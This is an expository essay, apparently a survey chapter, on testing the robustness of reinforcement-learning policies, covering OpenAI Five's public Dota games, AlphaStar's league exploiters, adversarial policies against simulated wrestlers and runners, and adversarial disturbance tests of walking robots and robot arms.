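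OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the match indicated a very high level of skill, but didn't prove that the system could handle everything human players might try. An earlier OpenAI bot had beaten several professionals at a one-against-one version of the game, but members of the public then beat it with odd strategies. When OpenAI announced the public games, it said it did not know how vulnerable OpenAI Five was to such strategies.

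Irpan (2019), a researcher blogging the day after the match, fully expected someone to find a trick that the system handled badly, because so many people would be trying. The same post quotes Johan Sundstein, one of the beaten champions, who thought his team would immediately win one game in five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games.

### Four days of public games

From 18 to 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before play had begun. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

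The losses were concentrated in a few teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team accounted for ten of OpenAI Five's 42 losses. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reported that the team won those ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight about once in a thousand attempts, so OpenAI Five was probably the weaker side against this team's strategy.

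The winning team avoided the large group fights at which OpenAI Five excelled. Its players spread out and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map, a strategy called split-pushing. They killed the enemy's creeps, which are small computer-controlled soldiers, before the creeps reached the team's own buildings and made them easier to damage. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the Ancient, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

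Training could not fix some of these weaknesses. Hand-written rules, not the policy, decided the order in which heroes bought items. A developer who posts as nadipity explained on Reddit that rules also decided when the system bought wards, which let a team see parts of the map. Sundstein had said after the OG match that the system had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, and these rules may have contributed. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that training would not change, but thought the system could learn to handle invisibility.

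Brockman also said, in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, that nobody had found an "easy-to-execute" exploit of the kind that defeats hand-programmed bots. The evidence mostly supports this. The first human win came only after 459 games, even though players were sharing ideas online, and the 115 players who won at least once were very good, with 63% in the game's top rank. But the public matches ran for four days, and a strategy that worked ten times in a row might have spread had they run for a month.

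### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into the training of AlphaStar, a system that learned to play StarCraft II. In this game, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. StarCraft strategies are often non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Plain self-play can get stuck in such cycles, as it did in the simple game that Hernandez and colleagues studied.

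*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the remedy, a league of agents with different roles. Twelve agents trained at once, four for each of the game's three playable races, and all of them started from policies trained to imitate human games. The system regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

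Three of the twelve were main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to be strong. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league, with a preference for those they found hardest. The remaining 15% were against strong past exploiters and old rivals that they had forgotten how to beat. If x is the agent's win rate against a past player, the chance of drawing that player is proportional to

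(1 − x)^p

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Suppose p = 2 and an agent beats three past players 99%, 70% and 30% of the time. It will then meet them in about 0.02%, 15.5% and 84.5% of these games. The δ-uniform rule used for the sumo wrestlers considers only an opponent's age, so it would have given the nearly harmless first player as much time as the dangerous third.

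The other nine agents were exploiters. A main exploiter trained only to beat the main agents, even if its strategy was useless against other agents. When it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset it to the imitation policy so that it would look for a new strategy. League exploiters searched in the same way for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

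Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in a smaller experiment with one race and one map, using Elo, a rating system in which a higher number means more wins. Main agents alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. They also compared ways of choosing opponents when there were no exploiters. An agent trained only by self-play was rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also practised against past players. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods, so its rating barely reflected how much it had forgotten.

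They also counted cycles of three players in the full league, where each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This ratio of 15,000 to 1 is too large to be explained by the greater number of possible trios that include an exploiter. If a quarter of the players were main agents, for example, about one trio in 64 would contain only main agents. The main agents therefore had a fairly consistent ranking from weak to strong, while the exploiters had narrow strategies that beat some players and lost to others.

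DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. This result measures average-case performance, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the server's matchmaking system, with 30 games per race in the final stage. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions don't measure how well it would resist an opponent who played it repeatedly, and they ended an earlier stage of testing when the accounts lost their anonymity. OpenAI's public games were a harder test in this respect, because people knew what they were playing and could return with a new plan.

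The best evidence on AlphaStar's weaknesses comes from its training league, where the main exploiters became less successful over time. This is encouraging, but each exploiter had limited time to find a winning strategy, so the decline shows only that weaknesses became harder to find.

### Exploitability

Game theorists measure how far a policy falls short against its most damaging opponent with a quantity called exploitability. It applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(σ, π) be the average result of an opponent σ against the policy π, and let v be the average result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of π is

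ε(π) = max u(σ, π) − v, over all possible opponents σ

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, perfect play means choosing each move a third of the time. Both players then average 0, so v = 0. A policy that always plays rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1, the largest possible. Another policy might play rock half of the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Against it, paper wins half of the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25, so this policy's exploitability is 0.25.

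In a complicated game, nobody can try every opponent. Researchers can only train one, call it σ′, and measure how well it does. Since σ′ is one of the opponents over which the formula takes the maximum,

u(σ′, π) − v ≤ ε(π)

The measured result is therefore a lower bound on how much an opponent can exploit the policy. Suppose someone trains an adversary against the policy that plays rock half of the time, and the adversary stops improving when it plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. It averages 0.15, although always playing paper would average 0.25. An adversary that got stuck on scissors would average −0.25, and a tester who saw only its losses might think the policy was safe. A successful adversary proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the adversary was badly trained.

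A policy can be highly exploitable just because it is weaker than the best, without having a hidden flaw. After the public games, OpenAI's researchers trained a second Dota system, Rerun, from scratch with about 20% of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The two sides in Dota have nearly equal chances, so v is about 50%, and the exploitability of OpenAI Five was at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50 or so. Rerun had become better by training in the same general way as OpenAI Five, without being trained to exploit it.

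### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found opponents that could beat a policy without being good at the game. The researchers attacked eleven of the simulated wrestlers and footballers whose trained policies Bansal and colleagues had published: three kickers from Kick and Defend, one runner from You Shall Not Pass, three humanoid sumo wrestlers and four sumo ants.

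Earlier attacks on neural networks had mostly added small amounts of noise to their input images. Gleave and colleagues considered this unrealistic for a robot, because an attacker usually has no access to its sensors. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but can't erase a building from the picture. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker control only the opponent's body. Each victim's observations included the positions of the opponent's joints, so the opponent could change those observations by moving.

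They also kept the victim's policy fixed, which turned the match into an ordinary learning problem for one agent. Normally the next state of a two-player game depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim always follows the same policy π, its reactions become part of the environment, as predictable in principle as friction or gravity:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

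T gives the probabilities of the next state in the original game, and T′ gives them from the adversary's point of view. The adversary only needs to play repeatedly against the victim, without knowing anything about its network. The victim also never changes, unlike an opponent in self-play.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop training it so that it doesn't acquire new faults. They restricted the attack to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. For example, a careful driver has to brake for somebody who keeps stepping into the road, which isn't a fault in the driving.

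Each adversary trained for 20 million simulation steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. That was between 1.5% and 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps the victims had trained for. Its only reward came at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Unlike the victims, it never got an early reward for basic movement, which may partly explain its strange behaviour.

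For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random seeds, kept the best, and measured its win rate over 1,000 games. Picking the best run is reasonable here because one opponent is enough to show how badly the victim can lose.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the victim was the runner. The normal blocker, trained by Bansal and colleagues, won 47% of games against it, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. The adversary fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. If the runner and the normal blocker had both been playing perfectly, no other blocker could have won more than 47% against that runner, so the 39-point gap shows that at least one of them was playing imperfectly. The gap is also a lower bound on the combined exploitability of the two policies. How much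 of it is due to the runner is unclear, because nobody knows v, the blocker's win rate when both sides play perfectly.

The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either, but it did better against a typical kicker than the normal goalkeepers did.

A sumo wrestler who falls loses, so the humanoid adversary could not win by lying down. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, v is 0 because the two players have the same body and the same rules. Even if the adversary lost all the remaining games, it averaged 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so this victim's exploitability was at least 0.76 out of 1. The other two victims did better, losing 62% and 45% of games to the adversary, which was less than they lost to the best normal opponents.

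Gleave and colleagues had changed a rule that matters for these figures. In the original game, a match was a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. In their version, the player still standing won, because they wanted to allow attacks that work without contact. The new rule is sensible for a robustness test, since a wrestler that collapses on its own has failed, but some of the adversary's wins might have been draws under the old one. The new rule also applied to the normal opponents, so it gave the adversary no special advantage in the comparison with them.

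### Why the victims fell

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would beat the victims, which had trained against opponents that stood, ran and tackled. They matched the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that never moved. In the sumo games and You Shall Not Pass, each won less than 1% of the time. The runner could easily get past a motionless body on the floor, so the adversary's success depended on the particular way it moved or lay. The result was less clear in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalkeepers won as much as 30% to 50% of games, so almost any goalkeeper would have won some of the games that the adversary won.

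Another possibility was that the adversary physically got in the way. To test this, the researchers made a "masked" copy of each victim, whose input for the opponent's position was fixed at a typical starting value. The masked victim could detect a collision but not the adversary's actual position. They tested it against the same opponents as before. The table gives the blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass.

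| Blocker | Against the normal victim | Against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% or less |

When the victim could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of games against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning through what the victim saw of its body, and could rarely stop a runner that did not see it. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games. An ideal reasoner never does worse with extra information, because it can ignore it, but these networks had not learned to do so.

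The masked victim was not safer overall. It lost badly to the normal blocker, and this adversary had trained against the unmasked victim. An adversary trained against the masked victim might have found a different way to win, such as getting in its path.

The four win rates also form a cycle, so no ranking of the policies from best to worst fits all four results. The adversary beats the normal victim, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked victim, which beats the adversary. This was surprising in a game of running and blocking, where a professional athlete reliably beats an amateur. Gleave and colleagues concluded that researchers should be careful with self-play and other methods that assume a policy is better in general if it beats stronger opponents.

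They suspected that the attack's success also depended on how much of the victim's input the adversary controlled. In sumo, the victim observes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent and 15 for those of an ant. The attack worked much less well on the ants, which fits this suspicion. But an ant also stands on four legs and is harder to topple, which might explain the result instead. A better experiment would keep the body and the game the same and hide some of the opponent's joints from the victim.

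A later experiment suggests that observations with few numbers are not enough to protect an agent. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers trained five simulated robots in a small world that they could observe completely, alongside a simulated person who acted at random. They then trained three adversaries against each robot to take the person's place. In a typical failure, the adversary learned to make the robot freeze by loitering near a corner. The robots had trained only with a person who acted at random, so they were much less prepared than the ants, which had trained against capable rivals. Both results could be right if training against good opponents protects an agent more than small observations do.

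Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 values inside the victims' networks at each step, over 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to those values. They then calculated how probable the values were under that model when the victim faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable values, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, and it won almost no games of sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Unusual network activity alone therefore can't explain why the victims fell. It would also be an unreliable sign of an attack, because in humanoid sumo, normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced values as improbable as the random opponent's.

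### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to let the victim practise against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions in You Shall Not Pass. In one, the victim trained only against the adversary. In the other, each episode used either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random. Both cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. (Their paper gives the original rate as 86% in one place and 87% in another, and the normal blocker's as 47% and 48%.)

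After retraining, the victim that had trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. The victim trained against a mix of opponents did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original victim may have relied on cues about the opponent that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate. Retraining might then have removed useful habits along with the weakness.

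They then trained a new adversary against each retrained victim, by the same method. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original victim. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it.

Gleave and colleagues see some hope in that change, because the contortions no longer worked on the retrained victims and the attackers had to interfere with them physically. They propose retraining on a larger scale, adding new adversaries to a pool of opponents throughout training. AlphaStar's league, developed at about the same time, used its exploiters in a similar way. One round of retraining on a single victim can't show whether the process would end with a robust policy or continue to produce new weaknesses.

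### Whether any fixed policy can be beaten

An obvious objection to these results is that an opponent able to practise against a fixed policy for millions of steps will eventually find a way to beat it, so the experiment may show nothing special about the victims.

This is not true in general. A rock-paper-scissors policy that picks each move at random with equal probability is fixed, and no opponent can gain anything by studying it. The objection is much closer to the truth for learned policies in complicated games, because they are never perfect and some opponent will do better against them than against perfect play. Gleave and colleagues accept that their result may seem unsurprising at first. They reply that self-play was supposed to make these victims robust, and that other researchers had relied on it to prepare agents for games against people. They think the experiment shows that a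 self-play policy that looks strong can have serious weaknesses that are hard to find by ordinary testing.

The controls are stronger evidence for the reply than the win rates. An opponent that had simply become better at blocking, as Rerun had become better at Dota, would still have blocked well when the victim couldn't see it, but this adversary was nearly helpless. A person watching it lie on the floor would not have expected it to win. It won by exploiting one runner's reactions, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had.

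Practice against a fixed opponent was not always enough for the adversaries to succeed. They failed to defeat the ants, and they did no better than normal opponents against at least one of the three humanoid wrestlers. Another training method might have succeeded.

The objection is stronger as a limit on what can be concluded from the figures. The 86%, the clearest of the masked results and all the retraining come from a single runner policy, because You Shall Not Pass had only one victim. That policy was also frozen, so it could not adapt. A human runner who kept falling over in front of an opponent lying on the ground would soon try looking away, and the masked victim's results show that this would have worked. A frozen policy is as vulnerable in its thousandth match as in its first, and anyone free to practise against it can learn to make it fall. The victims were also small networks in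 simple simulated games. In 2020 it was still possible that much stronger policies would have no such weaknesses, but the same method later defeated superhuman Go programs.

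## Tests with pushes, slips and sensor errors, 2019 to 2025

People will bump into robots, their feet will slip, and their sensors will give slightly wrong readings. Engineers usually prepare a policy for these problems with domain randomisation, then test it with disturbances they pick by hand or draw at random. In 2024, researchers in Zurich found that a simulated walking robot could pass such tests without falling and still have a weakness that made it fall every time that weakness was exploited.

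### How domain randomisation works

Engineers list the simulator properties that might not match reality, such as friction, masses, delays and sensor noise, and choose a range for each. During training, the simulator keeps drawing new values from these ranges. The policy does not receive the values, so it has to learn movements that work for all of them. In *X-WBC* (2026), a model that controls nine humanoid robots, the static friction coefficient varies from 0.3 to 1.6, and the centre of mass shifts up to 7.5 cm forward or backward from its normal position.

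Nobody has measured a real floor's friction exactly. If it lies within the range used in training, the policy has already trained on similar friction, and the real floor should be like another training variation.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a neural network on simulated pictures to estimate how a cube was lying in a robot's hand. When the simulated scenes never varied, the error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated pictures and 129 degrees on real ones. When the scenes were varied at random, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

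Randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. Real joints flex a little, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) notes that varying the properties of rigid body parts cannot reproduce this. Randomisation also does not always produce a robust policy. *ControlHarbor* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers for simulated robots. In its tests, randomisation enabled a two-legged walker to withstand disturbances that made an ordinary learned policy fall, but the walker scored lower. On a one-legged hopper, the policy trained with randomisation failed every robustness test, even after twice as much training, while the coding agents' controllers passed the basic robustness test in six of nine sessions.

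The ranges are also hard to choose. Too much variation makes the task difficult to learn, and too little leaves the policy unprepared for the real robot, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the announcement of Akkaya and colleagues' work. Akkaya and colleagues let the ranges grow automatically. For each property, the simulator draws a value uniformly at random between a lower and an upper edge, which start equal. From time to time it sets one property to an edge of its range, draws the others as usual, and records how many goals the policy reaches in an episode. The edge moves outwards if the average is above a set threshold, and back in if it is below a second, lower threshold.

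By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Akkaya and colleagues summarise the width of all d ranges in one number:

w = (1/d) · Σ log(Hᵢ − Lᵢ)

Their best policy reached w = 0.479. For a policy trained with hand-set ranges, they estimated that w was at most −0.569 by checking how far the ranges could grow before the policy failed. The difference is 1.048, so the best policy's ranges were typically about 2.9 times as wide (e^1.048).

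The researchers first compared the two approaches on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand until it matched a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. After equal training, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 targets in simulation, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. The order reversed on the real hand, where they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials each. The researchers also retested their earlier block-turning policy, which had once averaged 18.8 on the real hand. It now averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

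### The hand and the Rubik's Cube

In October 2019, OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the learned policy only had to flip the cube and turn its top face without dropping it. The policy had trained in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. To save work, they started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as difficult as solving it. Every trial used the same 43-step scramble (26 face turns and 17 flips). A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. The "half" column shows how often the hand completed at least 22 steps, and the "full" column how often it completed all 43.

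| Training ranges | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, several months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
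| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full scramble in two of ten trials. With so few trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If all 43 steps were equally hard, a 20% chance of completing them would mean a success rate of about 96% per step, so even a small chance of dropping the cube at each step adds up over a long task.

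OpenAI described its video of a full solve as unedited and playing in real time. That rules out misleading cuts, but not a low success rate. The announcement gave success rates of 60% in general and "only 20%" for the hardest scramble. However, the 60% was for a cube that needs 15 face turns, and the announcement didn't mention that both figures came from the cube with built-in sensors. The hardest scramble was an unusually difficult test, because it needs 26 turns and almost every cube needs fewer.

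The researchers also improvised disturbances that the policy had not met in training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes in these tests, and write only that the hand could still perform multiple turns and flips under every disturbance. OpenAI's announcement said it could perform "most" turns and flips, though not at peak performance. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the hand had solved the cube with the glove on, with fingers bound together and with the giraffe prodding it. The policy completed the full scramble in only two of ten undisturbed trials, so solving the cube under these disturbances would have been remarkable.

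Akkaya and colleagues ran one measured perturbation test, in simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, they had the hand flip the cube up to 50 times and disabled a randomly chosen joint partway through. The chance of failure jumped and then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but the hand never fully recovered its earlier performance. Unlike the giraffe test, this experiment measured how much a disturbance raises the chance of failure and how long the effect lasts.

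### An adversary for a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the method that had beaten the simulated wrestlers and applied it to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They froze a walking controller and trained a second network, the adversary, to choose disturbances that would make the robot fall.

They first tested a small controller that had no view of the ground and walked the robot forward on a flat simulated floor. The four standard push tests were a constant push of random size, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum size whose random direction changed every two seconds, and a random blow lasting 0.2 seconds. No push could exceed 100 newtons along either axis, roughly a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. None of the four tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limits, made the robot fall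 in every trial.

This comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of searching. The adversary could adjust its push at every step of the controller, while the random pushes changed at most once every two seconds, so some of its advantage may have come from speed. But in a later test, an adversary limited to five adjustments a second and without access to the robot's joint positions still toppled the robot after 1.4 seconds on average, though it could also alter the robot's steering commands.

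The second target was a much stronger controller, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. It rarely failed in the real world. Here the adversary could change the speed and turning commands and the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading, and could apply small forces to its feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. Shi and colleagues used experience with real robots to limit commands to 0.5 metres per second in any direction, forces to 15 newtons and orientation errors to 3 degrees. None could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds.

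The adversary's training maximises

E[ Σ γ^t · (−alive(t) + aux(t)) ] − λ · ‖θ₁‖ · ‖θ₂‖ · … · ‖θₙ‖

The term alive(t) is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point at every step the robot survives. The term aux(t) also rewards the adversary for tilting or shaking the body and for overloading the joints, so that it learns from near misses before it causes a fall. The discount factor is γ.

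The last part of the formula is the penalty that keeps disturbances smooth. ‖θᵢ‖ measures the size of the weights in layer i of the adversary's network, and the product of these sizes limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the adversary jumped back and forth between the largest disturbances allowed. These jumps also toppled the robot in simulation, but real sensor errors do not keep jumping between extremes.

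An adversary trained only to reduce the walking controller's reward did not make the robot fall. That reward depends largely on following speed commands, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly. To find falls, testers have to reward the adversary for causing them.

Within these limits, the adversary could not topple the robot through commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone, but it could by combining any two of them. This controller would therefore have passed tests that checked each kind of disturbance separately.

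Shi and colleagues then tried the attack on the real ANYmal. They couldn't reproduce the simulated foot forces, so the adversary controlled only the commands and the orientation errors. The robot stayed up when they limited the errors to 2 degrees but lost its balance when they allowed 3 degrees. Both results matched the simulation. A safety stop activated just before the real robot hit the floor. They don't report a failure rate over repeated attempts, so these trials confirm that the weakness is real but don't show how reliably the attack works.

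An error of 3 degrees is realistic. When the researchers compared ANYmal's own estimates with motion-capture measurements, the errors peaked at almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. Normally nothing makes those peaks occur at the worst moment, which may be why the controller had rarely failed in use.

### Attack, retraining and renewed attack

After a successful attack, Shi and colleagues continued training the controller with the adversary included, then trained a new adversary against the retrained controller. Two experiments with the small controller show why they needed the second attack.

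In the first experiment, the researchers let an adversary push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. The adversary made the robot fall, and they retrained the controller against it. A new adversary that could push in any direction still made the robot fall with the retrained controller, mostly by pushing it in the direction the first adversary could not use.

In the second experiment, the controller had originally been trained with random pushes only from roughly in front and behind. The first adversary exposed this gap by toppling the robot with pushes from one side. After retraining, the controller resisted these pushes, but the second adversary exposed a remaining weakness to pushes from the other side. The robot withstood pushes from both sides only after another round of retraining.

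An adversary tends to keep using the first way it finds to make the robot fail, so a tester who fixes only that weakness may leave a similar one in place. Shi and colleagues found more kinds of failure by changing the rewards in aux(t). Different settings led the adversary to make the robot fall, make its body hit a front leg, or overload a knee motor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

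Retraining worked better for the competition controller. The adversary replaced random disturbances only 5% of the time, because a robot that faces too many successful attacks becomes overcautious. Afterwards, a new adversary could not topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up while an operator pushed it during the attack. Retraining barely affected normal walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains.

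This is a better outcome than in You Shall Not Pass, where new adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as before. The tight limits on the attack probably helped, because a controller can learn to cope with 15 newtons at the feet more easily than with everything another humanoid body can do. A better adversary might still have succeeded.

### Disturbances applied by hand

People testing robot arms often interfere with the task themselves. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained arms on eight jobs, including folding towels, unscrewing a nut and pushing a T-shaped block into place. The policies first imitated demonstrations by human operators and then improved through reinforcement learning on the real robots. The better of two imitation methods had an average success rate of 68%, while the fully trained policies succeeded in all 1,000 undisturbed trials. In a shopping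 mall, one robot made orange juice for visitors for about seven hours without a failure.

People then disturbed five of these tasks or stages while the policy was working, without any retraining.

| Task | Disturbance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, while grasping | Pulling or dragging the towel | 90% |
| Towel folding, before the fold | Pulling or dragging the towel | 90% |
| Unscrewing | Turning against the robot for up to four seconds | 100% |
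| Block pushing | Dragging the block away several times | 100% |
| Box folding | Dragging, pushing and tapping | 100% |

The average is 96%. This is much better evidence than the giraffe, because Lei and colleagues counted successes and because people in homes and factories will pull on a towel that a robot is folding. The test is still small if there were about ten trials per disturbance, as the round percentages suggest. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and nearly 100%.

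The way people choose disturbances is a bigger limitation. They pick moments and movements that seem likely to cause trouble, but their intuition about a neural network may be poor. They can't react within hundredths of a second, and they tend to try one kind of interference at a time, which would not have exposed the competition controller's weakness. Lei and colleagues also describe how people disturbed the objects but not how hard they pushed or pulled, so another laboratory could not repeat the test exactly or find the force at which the policy starts to fail.

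To test how well people find weaknesses, Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated ANYmal. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons and to change its steering commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three succeeded. The robot lasted an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds against these three, compared with 1.4 seconds against the adversary. It was running the small controller, which had not even been trained with random pushes. The volunteers might have done better with hours of practice, but few testers spend that long attacking one robot.

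Nobody has published results from a search for attacks on the RL-100 policies, so it is unknown whether they have this kind of weakness. The 96% shows that they recover from the kinds of interference people thought of.

### Random or searched-for disturbances

Random tests can estimate how often a robot will fail, provided the test conditions resemble those it will meet in use. The small ANYmal controller had no falls in 1,000 trials, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% for pushes of that kind, and this estimate still holds after the adversary's success. An adversarial search can't provide such a rate because it finds a sequence of pushes that makes the robot fall, and that sequence might never occur by chance. The adversary also reads the robot's state and responds many times a second, unlike a person who bumps into the robot by accident.

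A disturbance found by search may also be an unfair test, because any robot will fall if pushed hard enough. The result means little unless the disturbances are kept within realistic limits. During training, an adversary can learn faster than the controller and overwhelm it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes this as a cause of overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

Random tests are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a robot falls only if a push points into a specific quarter of all directions at each of ten successive moments. Random pushes will cause this fall in about one in a million episodes (1 in 4^10), so a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If 1,000 robots each completed 1,000 episodes a day under the same random pushes, there would be about one fall a day.

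That calculation assumes each push is independent, but real disturbances are often related. ANYmal's errors in estimating its own tilt tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground and when something pushes it, which is when those errors are most dangerous. A test that draws each disturbance separately will therefore produce dangerous combinations less often than they occur in practice.

Many tests of legged robots use a fixed set of pushes instead of random ones, which makes results easy to compare. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), every controller completed every undisturbed episode, but over a grid of simulated pushes a new learned controller survived 77% and a conventional one 50%. *ADP* (2026) averages results for a humanoid pushed from the front, the back and both sides. Such a test would miss a weakness to diagonal pushes,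 and the physical two-legged robot Bolt was among its weakest in those directions. A committee of the standards body ASTM is drafting an even simpler test, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings into a standing robot. In a trial on the four-legged Unitree Go2, described in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), the ball always started from the same height but did not always strike the same spot, because the robot's posture varied slightly.

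In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared random disturbances with ones chosen by a trained adversary, using the same controllers for simulated Unitree G1 humanoids. Both kinds of disturbance altered the robots' sensor readings, actions and motor strength, within the same limits. The adversary was penalised for every step at which it intervened, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments. As a robot walked across a flat floor towards some stairs, the adversary left it alone until it was about to climb, then made it fall with a few small disturbances.

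In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) used a program that built terrains out of eight bumps and hollows, kept the ones on which a simulated robot performed worst, and sorted them by type of failure, such as stumbling or veering off course. They tested each robot on hard terrains generated at random and on terrains the program had found that the robot had not been trained on.

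| Simulated robot and controller | Success, random | Success, searched for |
|---|---|---|
| G1, trained with random disturbances (Zhang and colleagues) | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| G1, trained against the adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| Two-legged Cassie, trained on hand-made terrains (Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues) | 92.8% | 74.3% |
| Four-legged ANYmal, trained on hand-made terrains (Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues) | 86.5% | 59.8% |

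On hand-made slopes, stairs and obstacles like those used in training, Cassie succeeded in 99.7% of episodes and ANYmal in 97.1%. The search also found an unexpected fault. Cassie consistently veered to one side when crossing a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width, so a tester building terrains by hand could easily have missed it.

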